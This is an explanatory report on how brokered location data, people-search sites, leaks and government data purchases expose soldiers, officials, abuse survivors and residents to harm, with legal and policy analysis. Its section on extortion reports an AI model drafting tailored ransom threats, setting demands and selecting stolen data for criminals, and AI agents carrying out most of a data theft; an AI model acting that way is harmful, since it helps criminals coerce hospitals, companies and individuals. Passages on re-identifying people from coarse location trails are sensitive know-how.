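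Someone can find gathering places by comparing the locations of several phones. One phone at an abandoned factory could belong to anybody, but if five phones that spent last month at the same barracks all turn up there, a unit has probably moved in. A contractor demonstrated this to senior US special operations officials in 2016, according to a letter to the Pentagon from Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026). He tracked phones from bases used by special operations units to a disused cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for American and allied forces.

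One soldier can't protect a unit just by switching off their own phone. If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 3 percent chance of carrying a phone that leaks its location, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent (1 − 0.97^100).

### Soldiers in Germany and the Middle East

In 2024, journalists at WIRED, the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the news site netzpolitik.org obtained phone locations that a US data broker was giving away as a sample of its subscription. heise online's *Media research* puts the sample at 3.6 billion locations. They came from 11 million devices. About one in 900 of these devices (12,313) seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

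Lawfare describes how the journalists followed phones from US barracks to offices, grocery stores and bars, and watched 189 devices move inside a high-security German installation. They also tracked four phones from Ramstein Air Base to brothels, information a foreign intelligence officer could use for blackmail. The broker had bought the data from a Lithuanian company, according to CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*.

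The investigation showed what a buyer could learn for free about people at these bases. It did not find a foreign operation or an attack. Some of the 12,313 devices must have belonged to contractors, civilian staff or people who live near a base.

In answers to questions from Congress on April 14, 2026, U.S. Central Command (2026), which directs American forces in the Middle East, said it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries using commercially sold phone location data to "target or surveil" its personnel. It listed these reports separately from its assessments of adversaries' capabilities, which suggests that the reports concerned actual or suspected activity.

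In its one-paragraph answer, Central Command did not name the adversary, say how many reports it had confirmed, link any of them to an attack or a casualty, or mention AI. Its phrase "target or surveil" would also cover an adversary who only watched. The press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), omits "surveil" from its headline and presents the reports as established fact. Lawmakers asked for details without success, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data*, and Central Command told Stars and Stripes that it had nothing to add.

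Stars and Stripes had earlier reported that American troops in the region received threats, some over WhatsApp, apparently from the Iran-linked group Handala Hack. The messages said that the troops were under surveillance and that drones and missiles could hit them. The claim of surveillance may have been a bluff, since sending such a message takes only a phone number, but it could frighten a soldier's family either way.

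Personal phones may now be the main source of the data. Central Command allows them but restricts their location features. By August 2026, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command had confirmed that they disable the advertising ID on government devices. Yet location data from military sites was reportedly still for sale in September, when Wyden and Harrigan (2026) asked the Pentagon's inspector general to determine whether it came from troops' and contractors' own phones. They also raised the possibility that brokers can now recognize a phone without the ID. An assessor who counts only employer-issued devices could therefore miss most of the exposure.

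### The Minnesota shootings

On June 14, 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, shot and wounded Minnesota state senator John Hoffman and his wife at their home. About 90 minutes later he killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband in their home. He also drove to the homes of two other lawmakers. In his car, police found notebooks with the names of more than 45 officials and a list of 11 people-search sites, which sell or give away home addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives.

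Experts told The Record that no earlier evidence had tied a data broker so strongly to the murder of a public official. But 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* pointed out that a list of sites doesn't prove Boelter used them, and Hortman's address was also on her own campaign website. In June 2026, Boelter admitted in court that he had planned the attacks for months and had used people-finder websites to find the lawmakers' home addresses, according to MPR News' *Boelter pleads guilty in lawmaker attacks, agrees to two life sentences* (2026). The Justice Department's *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder* confirms that he pleaded guilty to every count, including two of stalking. AP's *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life* (2026) reported that a judge sentenced him in July to two life terms plus 40 years.

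The sites helped him, but someone prepared to plan for months could probably have found Hortman without them. They may have mattered more for the length of his list, since searching them for dozens of officials takes far less time than checking campaign pages or property registers one at a time, and he didn't need an AI agent to do it.

### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

People who hold cryptocurrency attract kidnappers because a person under threat can transfer a fortune in minutes, and no bank can reverse the transfer. A kidnapper could use a stolen customer list to find out who holds cryptocurrency and where they live. In 2020 hackers took the names and home addresses of about 270,000 customers of Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase disclosed that bribed support workers had copied customers' addresses and account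 balances.

Kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, in January 2025 and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. Balland was publicly known as a founder of the company, so his captors did not need a leaked list to choose him. To attribute a kidnapping to a leak, an investigator would need evidence such as a copy of the list in the kidnappers' possession or several victims who had only the company whose data leaked in common.

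### AI in extortion

The clearest evidence that AI helps people coerce others comes from data theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's model Claude against at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and threatened to publish the stolen data. Claude helped decide which data to take, read the victims' financial records to set the ransom, and wrote threats tailored to each victim.

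Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a few higher. Some of the plans Claude drew up included extorting the individuals whose records the criminal had taken. Anthropic does not say that he carried out this part, or that any organization paid.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases from that year. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for demanding payment not to publish stolen data, used Claude in several thefts. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and put the material on a public website to press the company to pay. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing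 nearly all of the work. One operator also ran a shop for stolen payment cards that displayed the cardholders' addresses on an interactive map, which could help burglars as well as card fraudsters.

In November, Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reported that Russian hackers had stolen hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company, then used AI to choose a ransom and negotiate. They sought $500,000. A person spending one minute on each of 200,000 files would need over 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Without AI, an extortionist would have to sample the files or make a general threat.

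These reports show what AI did in particular crimes. It is much less certain how many crimes would have failed without it, because ShinyHunters and others extorted companies before they had such tools. Anthropic calls its 2026 cases notable and novel, not typical, and it can observe only the use of its own models. The demands also went to organizations. For a private person, the documented danger is that an employer or a hospital loses their records and a criminal can then easily find the most embarrassing ones with AI.

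### Is violence limited by willingness or by information?

No case described here shows AI guiding a physical attack. The concern is based on the tests in which AI agents found names and addresses for a few dollars, and on cases such as the Minnesota attack, in which the attacker used addresses from the web.

Skeptics reply that very few people are willing to kill or kidnap anyone, and that those few will make the effort to find their target. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989 had paid a private investigator to get her address. Boelter spent months preparing. If nearly everyone determined enough to attack can already find the target, easier search adds almost no risk.

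Simple arithmetic shows where this holds. The expected number of attacks on a group in a year is

W × f × h

where W is the number of people who try to find a member of the group in order to harm them, f is the share who succeed, and h is the share of those who then attack. Better search raises f, which can't exceed 1. If 90 percent of would-be attackers can already find an official's home, perfect search would increase attacks by at most 11 percent. If only 10 percent can find a woman who has moved away from a violent partner, it could increase them tenfold. The skeptics are therefore mostly right about people whose addresses are public and may be badly wrong about people in hiding.

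W may also grow, because someone with a passing grudge who might not spend three months acting on it might spend three minutes. An attacker who hates a whole profession can choose whichever member is easiest to find, so the labor-cost argument applies to some violence as well as to fraud.

Some evidence from South Korea suggests that personal information can be harder to get than someone willing to commit the crime. *Masterminds and Fund Managers of 'Telegram Revenge-for-Hire' Channel Arrested in Succession* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports police as saying that revenge-for-hire crimes, which customers order through Telegram, surged from January 2026 and subsided after officers arrested three members of a delivery agency for illegally distributing personal information. Customers could pay others to carry out the crimes, so they mainly lacked a way to reach the victim. Police also arrested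 people who ran and financed the channel, so the loss of the data may not explain the whole decline.

### Ranking groups by exposure

A list of past attacks is a poor basis for ranking groups because famous victims dominate it. EPIC (2025) includes the murder of the Maryland judge Andrew Wilkinson outside his home in 2023 and the 2022 attack on Paul Pelosi, whose wife was then Speaker of the US House. These cases show that attackers go to people's homes, but not how they learned the addresses.

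For choosing data protections, the useful quantity is the harm that obtainable data add:

N × a × (f − f₀) × h

Here N is the size of the group, a is the share of members whom someone tries to find in a given year, and f₀ is the chance of finding them if the data were gone. Suppose the invented town has 300 abuse survivors who have moved to escape someone and 30 elected officials. In both groups, someone tries to find one in ten members each year and attacks one in ten of those found. Records on sale raise the chance of finding a survivor from 20 to 60 percent, and of finding an official from 90 to 98 percent. The records therefore add 1.2 attacks a year on survivors and 0.024 on officials, or about one every 42 years. The difference is mostly because the survivor group is ten times as large, but each survivor's added risk is also five times an official's. All the inputs are invented, and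 a local assessor would have to replace them with estimates from shelters, courts and police.

As a reasonable starting point, the table ranks five groups by how much data protection could help them, from most to least.

| Group | Who may look for them | What the attacker often lacks | What obtainable data can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse survivors who have moved | A former partner who knows their relatives and habits | The new address | The address itself, or a relative's record that leads to it |
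| Dissidents abroad | A government or its agents | The name behind an account, then an address | A link from writing to a name, which AI makes cheaper |
| Deployed soldiers | An armed adversary | Where the unit gathers, and when | Recent phone locations, which lose value once the unit moves |
| Judges | Litigants, defendants and their associates | A home address | A quick address, though a property register may also show it |
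| Elected officials | Strangers with a political grievance | Often nothing | Routines, and addresses for a long list of names |

This ranking is a judgment, and details can change it. An official who has kept her address private belongs higher, as does anyone who has received a credible threat. Soldiers would rank first if the adversary had missiles and recent data, because a single location could expose everyone there. Dissidents who write under their own names are less exposed to AI that identifies authors. Anthropic's 2026 report mentions surveillance systems that users built to identify and monitor dissidents. A ranking by need for guards, alarms and police patrols would put officials with public addresses first.

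An assessor can measure f directly by recruiting consenting volunteers from each group and trying to find their current home addresses. A human searcher gets an hour per person, and an AI agent gets one run. Repeating the search without broker records gives an estimate of f₀. The test is itself hazardous for abuse survivors, because it creates a new file of addresses and sends their names to search companies. Volunteers who recently moved for ordinary reasons can take their place, and the assessor should record only whether each search succeeded.

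## Judging exposure to governments that buy and combine data

Stalkers and kidnappers have to find a particular person, but a government can start with everyone because it already holds tax, benefit, vehicle and border records on most residents. It also has officers who can act on those records, and it can buy more data from private companies. In the United States, agencies can buy much of this data without a warrant, which is a judge's permission for a search, based on evidence that the search will probably turn up proof of a crime.

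### Purchase, pooling and search by AI

The US Defense Department acknowledges buying commercially available information but has not revealed how much, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The article is by a critic of these purchases, and its examples come from press reports and documents that lawmakers released. In 2020, Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The database sometimes includes people's browsing history and the contents of their messages.

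Pooling means joining records that residents gave to different agencies for different reasons. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the US tax service to match 1.28 million names and received the addresses of about 47,000 people, who had supplied them to pay their taxes. In November of that year, a federal judge ruled that the transfer was probably unlawful. The match worked for fewer than 4 percent of the names, so agencies' records may be much harder to join than the agencies assume when they plan.

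Older search tools linked datasets through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number. ICE has used one such tool, FALCON-SA, from the software company Palantir, to find connections between people across government and commercial databases. Language models can link records without a shared identifier, as the tests on forum accounts showed. Just Security points out that an analyst can also start with a trait instead of a person and ask for everyone who has it, such as people likely to join a protest against ICE or to organize an anti-abortion rally.

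This used to take a lot of labor. During the Vietnam War, a US Army program used some 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights and antiwar groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. The German phishing team's automated profiling and writing cost about 3 cents per person, so running it on all 260 million US adults would cost about $7.8 million. Many profiles would be thin or empty, but a government could fill them in from its own records.

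The labor-cost argument is stronger for governments than for most criminals because a government already has the means to act on what it learns. If analysts' time no longer limits how many residents a government can study, the main remaining limits are its intentions and the law.

### What requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Courts traditionally held that it did not cover records a person had left with a company, such as a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court departed from that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government needed a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of cell-tower location records, because such records show so much about a person's life. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court extended this reasoning to even short periods of location history,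 since one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

Neither decision concerned a purchase. Federal agencies say the warrant rule applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, so it doesn't cover buying data collected by apps. This has some logic, because the seller agrees to the sale and the agency gets only what a marketing firm could get. But the Court required a warrant because of what location records reveal, which is the same whether an agency demands the records or buys them.

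The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close this gap by barring federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require US phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be outside the country. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They are not allowed to target Americans this way, but when an American writes to a target, they collect that message too. The FBI and other agencies do not need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's communications.

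Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continues. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the program for a year at a time and last did so in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027.

In November, the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress takes office, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants it done by then, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". The law's critics hope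 it will, and 27 groups signed a letter asking congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

The warrant rule the groups want would cover only searches of Americans' communications, so agencies could still search for a foreigner's messages without a warrant. A population in Asia or Europe that uses US email and cloud services would therefore probably have little protection whether or not the rule is adopted.

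For US residents, the routes compare as follows:

| What the government does | Does a judge approve each case? |
|---|---|
| Orders a company to hand over location history | Yes, under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* |
| Buys location history from a broker | No, on the government's reading of the law |
| Collects a foreign target's messages with a resident | No; a court approves the whole program once a year |
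| Searches those messages for an American | No; the FBI approves its own searches |
| Takes records from another agency | Usually not, though some laws protect particular files, such as tax returns |

### Purchase limits in the defense bill

The defense bill could also limit what the Pentagon buys. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, and the Senate voted against bringing its own to the floor, the watchdog group POGO reported in September. The two chambers must now agree on a final text.

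House members have proposed limits of very different breadth. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), a one-sentence proposal that Representative Lauren Boebert filed with the House Rules Committee, would bar the Pentagon from spending money on data about any US citizen. Taken literally, that would forbid a credit check on a job applicant. A more precise 2025 proposal from Representative Warren Davidson, also filed with the committee, would have stopped the Pentagon from paying a third party for information that it would need a warrant, court order or subpoena to compel. In April 2026, Davidson tried to add a ban on broker purchases to a Section 702 renewal bill, and argued in a statement from his office that phones deserve the same protection as homes.

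House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists several floor amendments from Boebert and Davidson, but these deal with other subjects. The House did adopt a pilot program to stop phone apps from exposing service members to commercial tracking. In 2023, it also adopted a limit on the Pentagon's data purchases, which EPIC (2023) welcomed, but that year's final law left it out. Until Congress publishes the final text of the new bill, an assessor should assume that the Pentagon can keep buying residents' data without a warrant.

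### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One central question in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was whether such purchases count as surveillance. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, and its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates that follow from a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

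The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the restriction was unnecessary because US law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. A military that depends on a supplier's model also has reason not to let the supplier decide which lawful operations the model may support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the law permits too much. He said the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

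Both sides could be right about the law, because they mean different things by surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its large purchases of data as mass domestic surveillance. If so, a promise to obey the law leaves the Pentagon free to do much of what Amodei described.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but what that ban prevents also depends on whether the term covers purchased data. A company may also be reluctant to police how the military uses its models. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff who might object to particular military strikes, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial transcript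 quoted by Techdirt.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a national-security risk.

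Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. But the case concerns whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier in this way, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make buying residents' data any less lawful.

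### The Pentagon's internal rules

If contracts only require lawful use, people's exposure depends largely on the government's own rules. A 2024 policy framework directs intelligence agencies to take extra care with "sensitive" purchased data. Data count as sensitive if they include a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal volume of data on activities that reveal their pattern of life. The framework doesn't define "substantial" or list location tracking as sensitive, so each agency decides both questions for itself.

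The rules for AI are even less specific. On June 5, 2026, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and replaced it with one that requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but gives no procedure for doing so. A more detailed policy framework was due in September 2026. Its publication is unconfirmed, so an assessor should look for the text and read it before assuming it contains any safeguard.

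### Systems that turn data into lists

In January 2026, 404 Media reported on ELITE, an app that Palantir built for ICE. According to the user guide that 404 Media obtained, the app shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person, and scores how likely the recorded address is to be current. Some addresses come from the federal health department, which includes the Medicaid insurance program. The score covers only the address, so an officer could find the right person at home and still be wrong about whether the government may deport them.

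The Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. The officers said the system rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million people on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 in the first weeks of the war. Officers had checked a sample and found that about 90 percent of those marked were connected to militant groups, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

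The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check each target independently. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the system's records. Even by the army's account, the quality of a strike decision depends on how carefully the analyst checks the target.

In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch examined its mobile app in 2019 and found that it drew on records such as phone use, movements and electricity consumption. The app directed officers to investigate people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbors. That year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists also published a leaked police bulletin reporting that the platform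 had flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which the bulletin called "education and training", and criminally detained 706 more. Chinese officials called the documents fabricated. If the figures are genuine, about two in three people flagged that week were detained, which suggests that few safeguards protected people who were flagged.

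### How many flags are wrong

A list of flagged people can be mostly wrong even when the system that produced it is very accurate. Suppose a system flags 99 percent of future attackers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. A government applies it to 260 million adults, of whom 2,600 are future attackers.

- **Correct flags:** 2,600 × 0.99 = 2,574.
- **False flags:** 259,997,400 × 0.01 = about 2.6 million.

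Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, because almost everyone screened is innocent. The same thing happened with forum accounts that had no match. In the invented town, the system would flag about 780 of the 78,000 adults, and on average fewer than one of them would be a true target. For half of all flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

Checking every flag by hand would take 434 people a full year at 20 minutes per flag. At the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, it would take seven people, but they could hardly do more than confirm a name. A second test that was equally accurate and fully independent would cut the false flags to about 26,000, against 2,548 correct ones. But a second test that used the same broker file would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

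The same flag works well on a group that already contains many targets. If investigators used other evidence to narrow the search to 10,000 people, including all 2,600 targets, it would correctly flag 2,574 people and wrongly flag 74, so 97 percent of those flagged would be targets. This is a strong reason to treat searching a suspect group differently from screening a whole population, even when both use the same software.

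### The case for these searches, and the critics' reply

Officials argue they need such tools because no team of analysts could read millions of records in time to stop an attack. They also say the searches find real threats. The government told NPR that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. Officials also point to existing oversight. In 2024, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law, and the bureau's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

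The 60 percent figure shows that the program is useful, but not how much would be lost if the FBI needed a warrant to search for Americans. It also provides no evidence about purchased data. The search counts are better evidence for the government, since they show that the FBI could cut these searches by 94 percent while the program continued. But they also weaken its case against warrants, because 7,413 searches a year is about 20 a day, which courts could plausibly handle with an exception for emergencies. The number rose 34 percent from 2024 to 2025, which the intelligence agencies' own report called slight. Nobody outside the Pentagon can make a similar comparison for its data purchases, because it doesn't disclose their extent.

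Critics reply that internal approval is a weak check on a government that may want to use the data against its opponents. Just Security adds that analysts may trust a computer's answer too readily, and may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. It cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent. Someone wrongly flagged could lose an immigration benefit or be put on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a House subcommittee in June that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

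The arguments from speed and usefulness are most convincing when investigators already have a suspect or a small group, and weakest for screening everyone, because most flags will then be wrong. To judge a particular system, an assessor should ask the agency how many people it screens, how many it flags, and how many of those flags later prove correct. The assessor should also find out what an officer must check before acting on a flag, and how someone can learn of a mistake and have it corrected. If the agency won't answer, the assessor can reasonably estimate that the system wrongly flags at least 1 percent of the people it screens, or 780 adults in the invented town.

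## Applying data minimization

Data minimization means collecting, keeping and sharing only the data needed for a stated purpose. It acts mainly on the first of the four conditions for harm, because nobody can sell, steal or demand a record that was never made. It gets weaker at each later stage, since someone may already have a copy of a record by the time a company deletes it.

### Five choices, in order

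Suppose the bus company in the invented town wants an app that sells tickets and shows the next bus. It can ask the same five questions about every item of data the app might collect. If the answer to the first is no, it can skip the other four.

1. **Does the purpose need it?** To sell a child's ticket, the company must know that the passenger is under 16, but it doesn't need a birth date. If it never asks for one, nobody can get it from the company by purchase, theft, court order or bribing an employee. They may still get it elsewhere, since brokers sell most people's ages.
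2. **Can it stay on the device?** The phone can download the timetable and find the nearest stop itself. A thief or a government agency then can't take everyone's movements from the company's servers. Police who seize a phone, or a violent partner who knows the passcode, can still read that one phone.
3. **Can it be coarser?** Route planners need passenger counts for each stop and hour. A coarse location hides a front door from a stalker who gets a single point, but a long trail of coarse points still singles most people out. The company should therefore also drop the identifier that joins one trip to the next.
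4. **How soon can the company delete it?** If passengers have 14 days to claim a refund, the company can delete most details of a ticket on the fifteenth. That limits what a later thief or court order can reach.
5. **Who else receives it?** Map, advertising and crash-report components may all send data to the firms that made them. Removing a component cuts off its maker and any broker or agency that buys from it.

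Deleting old data reduces the amount stored much more than it reduces the danger. The 6,000 connected cars in the town sent their maker 4.8 million locations a day. Keeping them for a week instead of a year would cut the number stored from about 1.75 billion to 33.6 million, a 98 percent reduction. But a week of overnight locations is often enough to work out where a driver lives. Deletion mainly protects unusual trips, such as a visit to a clinic last spring, and it doesn't protect against a buyer who receives a new file every day.

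Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in the publishers' copyright suit. The order applied to new conversations until September.

### Who decides what is necessary

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied since May 2018, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes for ...". Under Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary". British law has the same minimization wording, and the UK regulator, the ICO, tells organizations to work out the minimum they need and hold no more.

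The weakness of data minimization is that the company chooses the purpose, so a firm that collects data for advertising can claim to need a great deal of it. The EU's Court of Justice set a limit in October 2024, when it ruled that Meta's advertising business could not use all the personal data the company obtained without restriction by time or type. Within that limit, regulators have to argue about necessity one company at a time.

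Maryland lets companies collect, process or share sensitive data only where "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the consumer requested. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026) amends the state's earlier privacy law but keeps this rule. Sensitive data include health, religion, immigration status and precise location. The rule has no exception for consent, so a flashlight app can't collect precise locations just because users tapped "agree". The law also bans the sale of sensitive data. The standard for other personal data is looser. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, collection must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the requested product or service.

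Maryland's privacy law is too new for anyone to know how well it works. It took effect on October 1, 2025, but Kelley Drye's *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)* notes that it doesn't apply to processing before April 1, 2026. Until April 2027, the state must also consider giving violators 60 days to correct a problem before taking enforcement action. The law covers only firms that handle data on at least 35,000 Marylanders, or at least 10,000 if they earn over a fifth of their revenue from selling data. It would not cover a bus app that had 20,000 users and sold no data. It also exempts state and local government, and banks covered by federal financial-privacy law.

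### Bans on selling precise location

Maryland was the first state to ban the sale of precise location data. Oregon's ban followed in January 2026 and Virginia's in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Joins Oregon, Maryland With Geolocation Data Sale Ban* (2026). All three bans limit the fifth choice, who else receives the data.

Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026) explains that Virginia's ban covers only sales for money. An app developer in Virginia who trades location data for free software may therefore fall outside the ban. Maryland and Oregon define a sale more broadly, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight.

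The ban also covers only data that locate a person to within 1,750 feet. The Record's *Virginia enacts ban on precise geolocation data sales* describes this distance as large enough to stop brokers from pinpointing where people live, work and worship. That is true of a single location but doubtful for a series of locations from the same phone. Suppose a broker lawfully sells locations accurate to half a mile, in a suburb with 2,000 residents per square kilometer. About 4,000 people live within half a mile of the phone's nighttime location. If one in 400 of them works in the same area as the phone's owner, only ten people match both locations, and a third regular place would probably single out the owner.

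### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed loosening parts of EU data law in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one change, data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. A firm holding phone location trails under advertising IDs could then have argued that the GDPR, including its minimization rule, didn't apply to it.

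The member states rejected that change. The Council of the EU announced their common position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. Companies could also train AI on personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", and people could object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

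Industry wanted more. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), written in September about an earlier draft, objects that member states had moved the AI-training ground from a binding article to a recital, the explanatory text at the front of a law. None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. Article 5(1)(c) remains unchanged until those negotiations finish.

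### Google's location history

Google made the second choice, keeping data on the device, for a very large number of phones. It had stored users' Location History on its own servers, which allowed police to use geofence warrants. Such a warrant makes a company search all its users' location data for every device that was in a given area at a given time, as the digital-rights group EFF explains. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020, according to Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s*. Apple reported 13 in the first half of 2022. It had never collected location data in a form that allowed such a search, as Daring Fireball's *Google to Change How It Handles Location History Data* (2023) points out.

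In December 2023 Google announced three changes to location history, now called Timeline. Each phone would store its own history. Users could still back it up to Google's servers, but with encryption that Google can't undo. For people turning the feature on, the phone would delete entries after three months by default, down from 18, according to the announcement quoted in emptywheel's *Google Kills the Geofence Capability*. 9to5Google (2024) reported in June that the change was still reaching users and that Google could no longer answer area-wide requests for history stored this way.

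Google announced this two and a half years before the *Chatrie* ruling, and it gives a different kind of protection, because even a court that approves a warrant can't make Google search records that Google doesn't have. Police did lose a source of leads. The FBI, for example, had used a geofence warrant to identify people inside the US Capitol during the attack of January 6, 2021. It is hard to estimate how much police lost, because a solved case rarely shows whether another lead would have worked.

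Much other location data stayed where it was:

- **Google's other records.** Google's terms say it may still collect locations from searches and other apps when Location History is off, according to EPIC's *Google’s Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023).
- **Search terms.** Police can still ask who searched for a particular address or name. EPIC's *Google’s Location Data Policy Update* argues that Google should promptly delete sensitive data of this kind too.
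- **Phone companies.** They log which tower each phone uses, and police can ask for every phone that connected to one tower.
- **Other apps.** A weather app that sends coordinates to an advertising exchange sends them just as before.

The change removes one large holder of location data from the town's inventory but not the brokers' files. It affected only people who had turned on Location History, which was off by default.

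### What happened when tracking got harder

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app can't read the advertising ID. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple's rule blocked the ID, but the apps contained about as many tracking components as before, and many still collected device details that can help recognize a phone. Some computed a shared substitute ID on a server, which broke Apple's rules.

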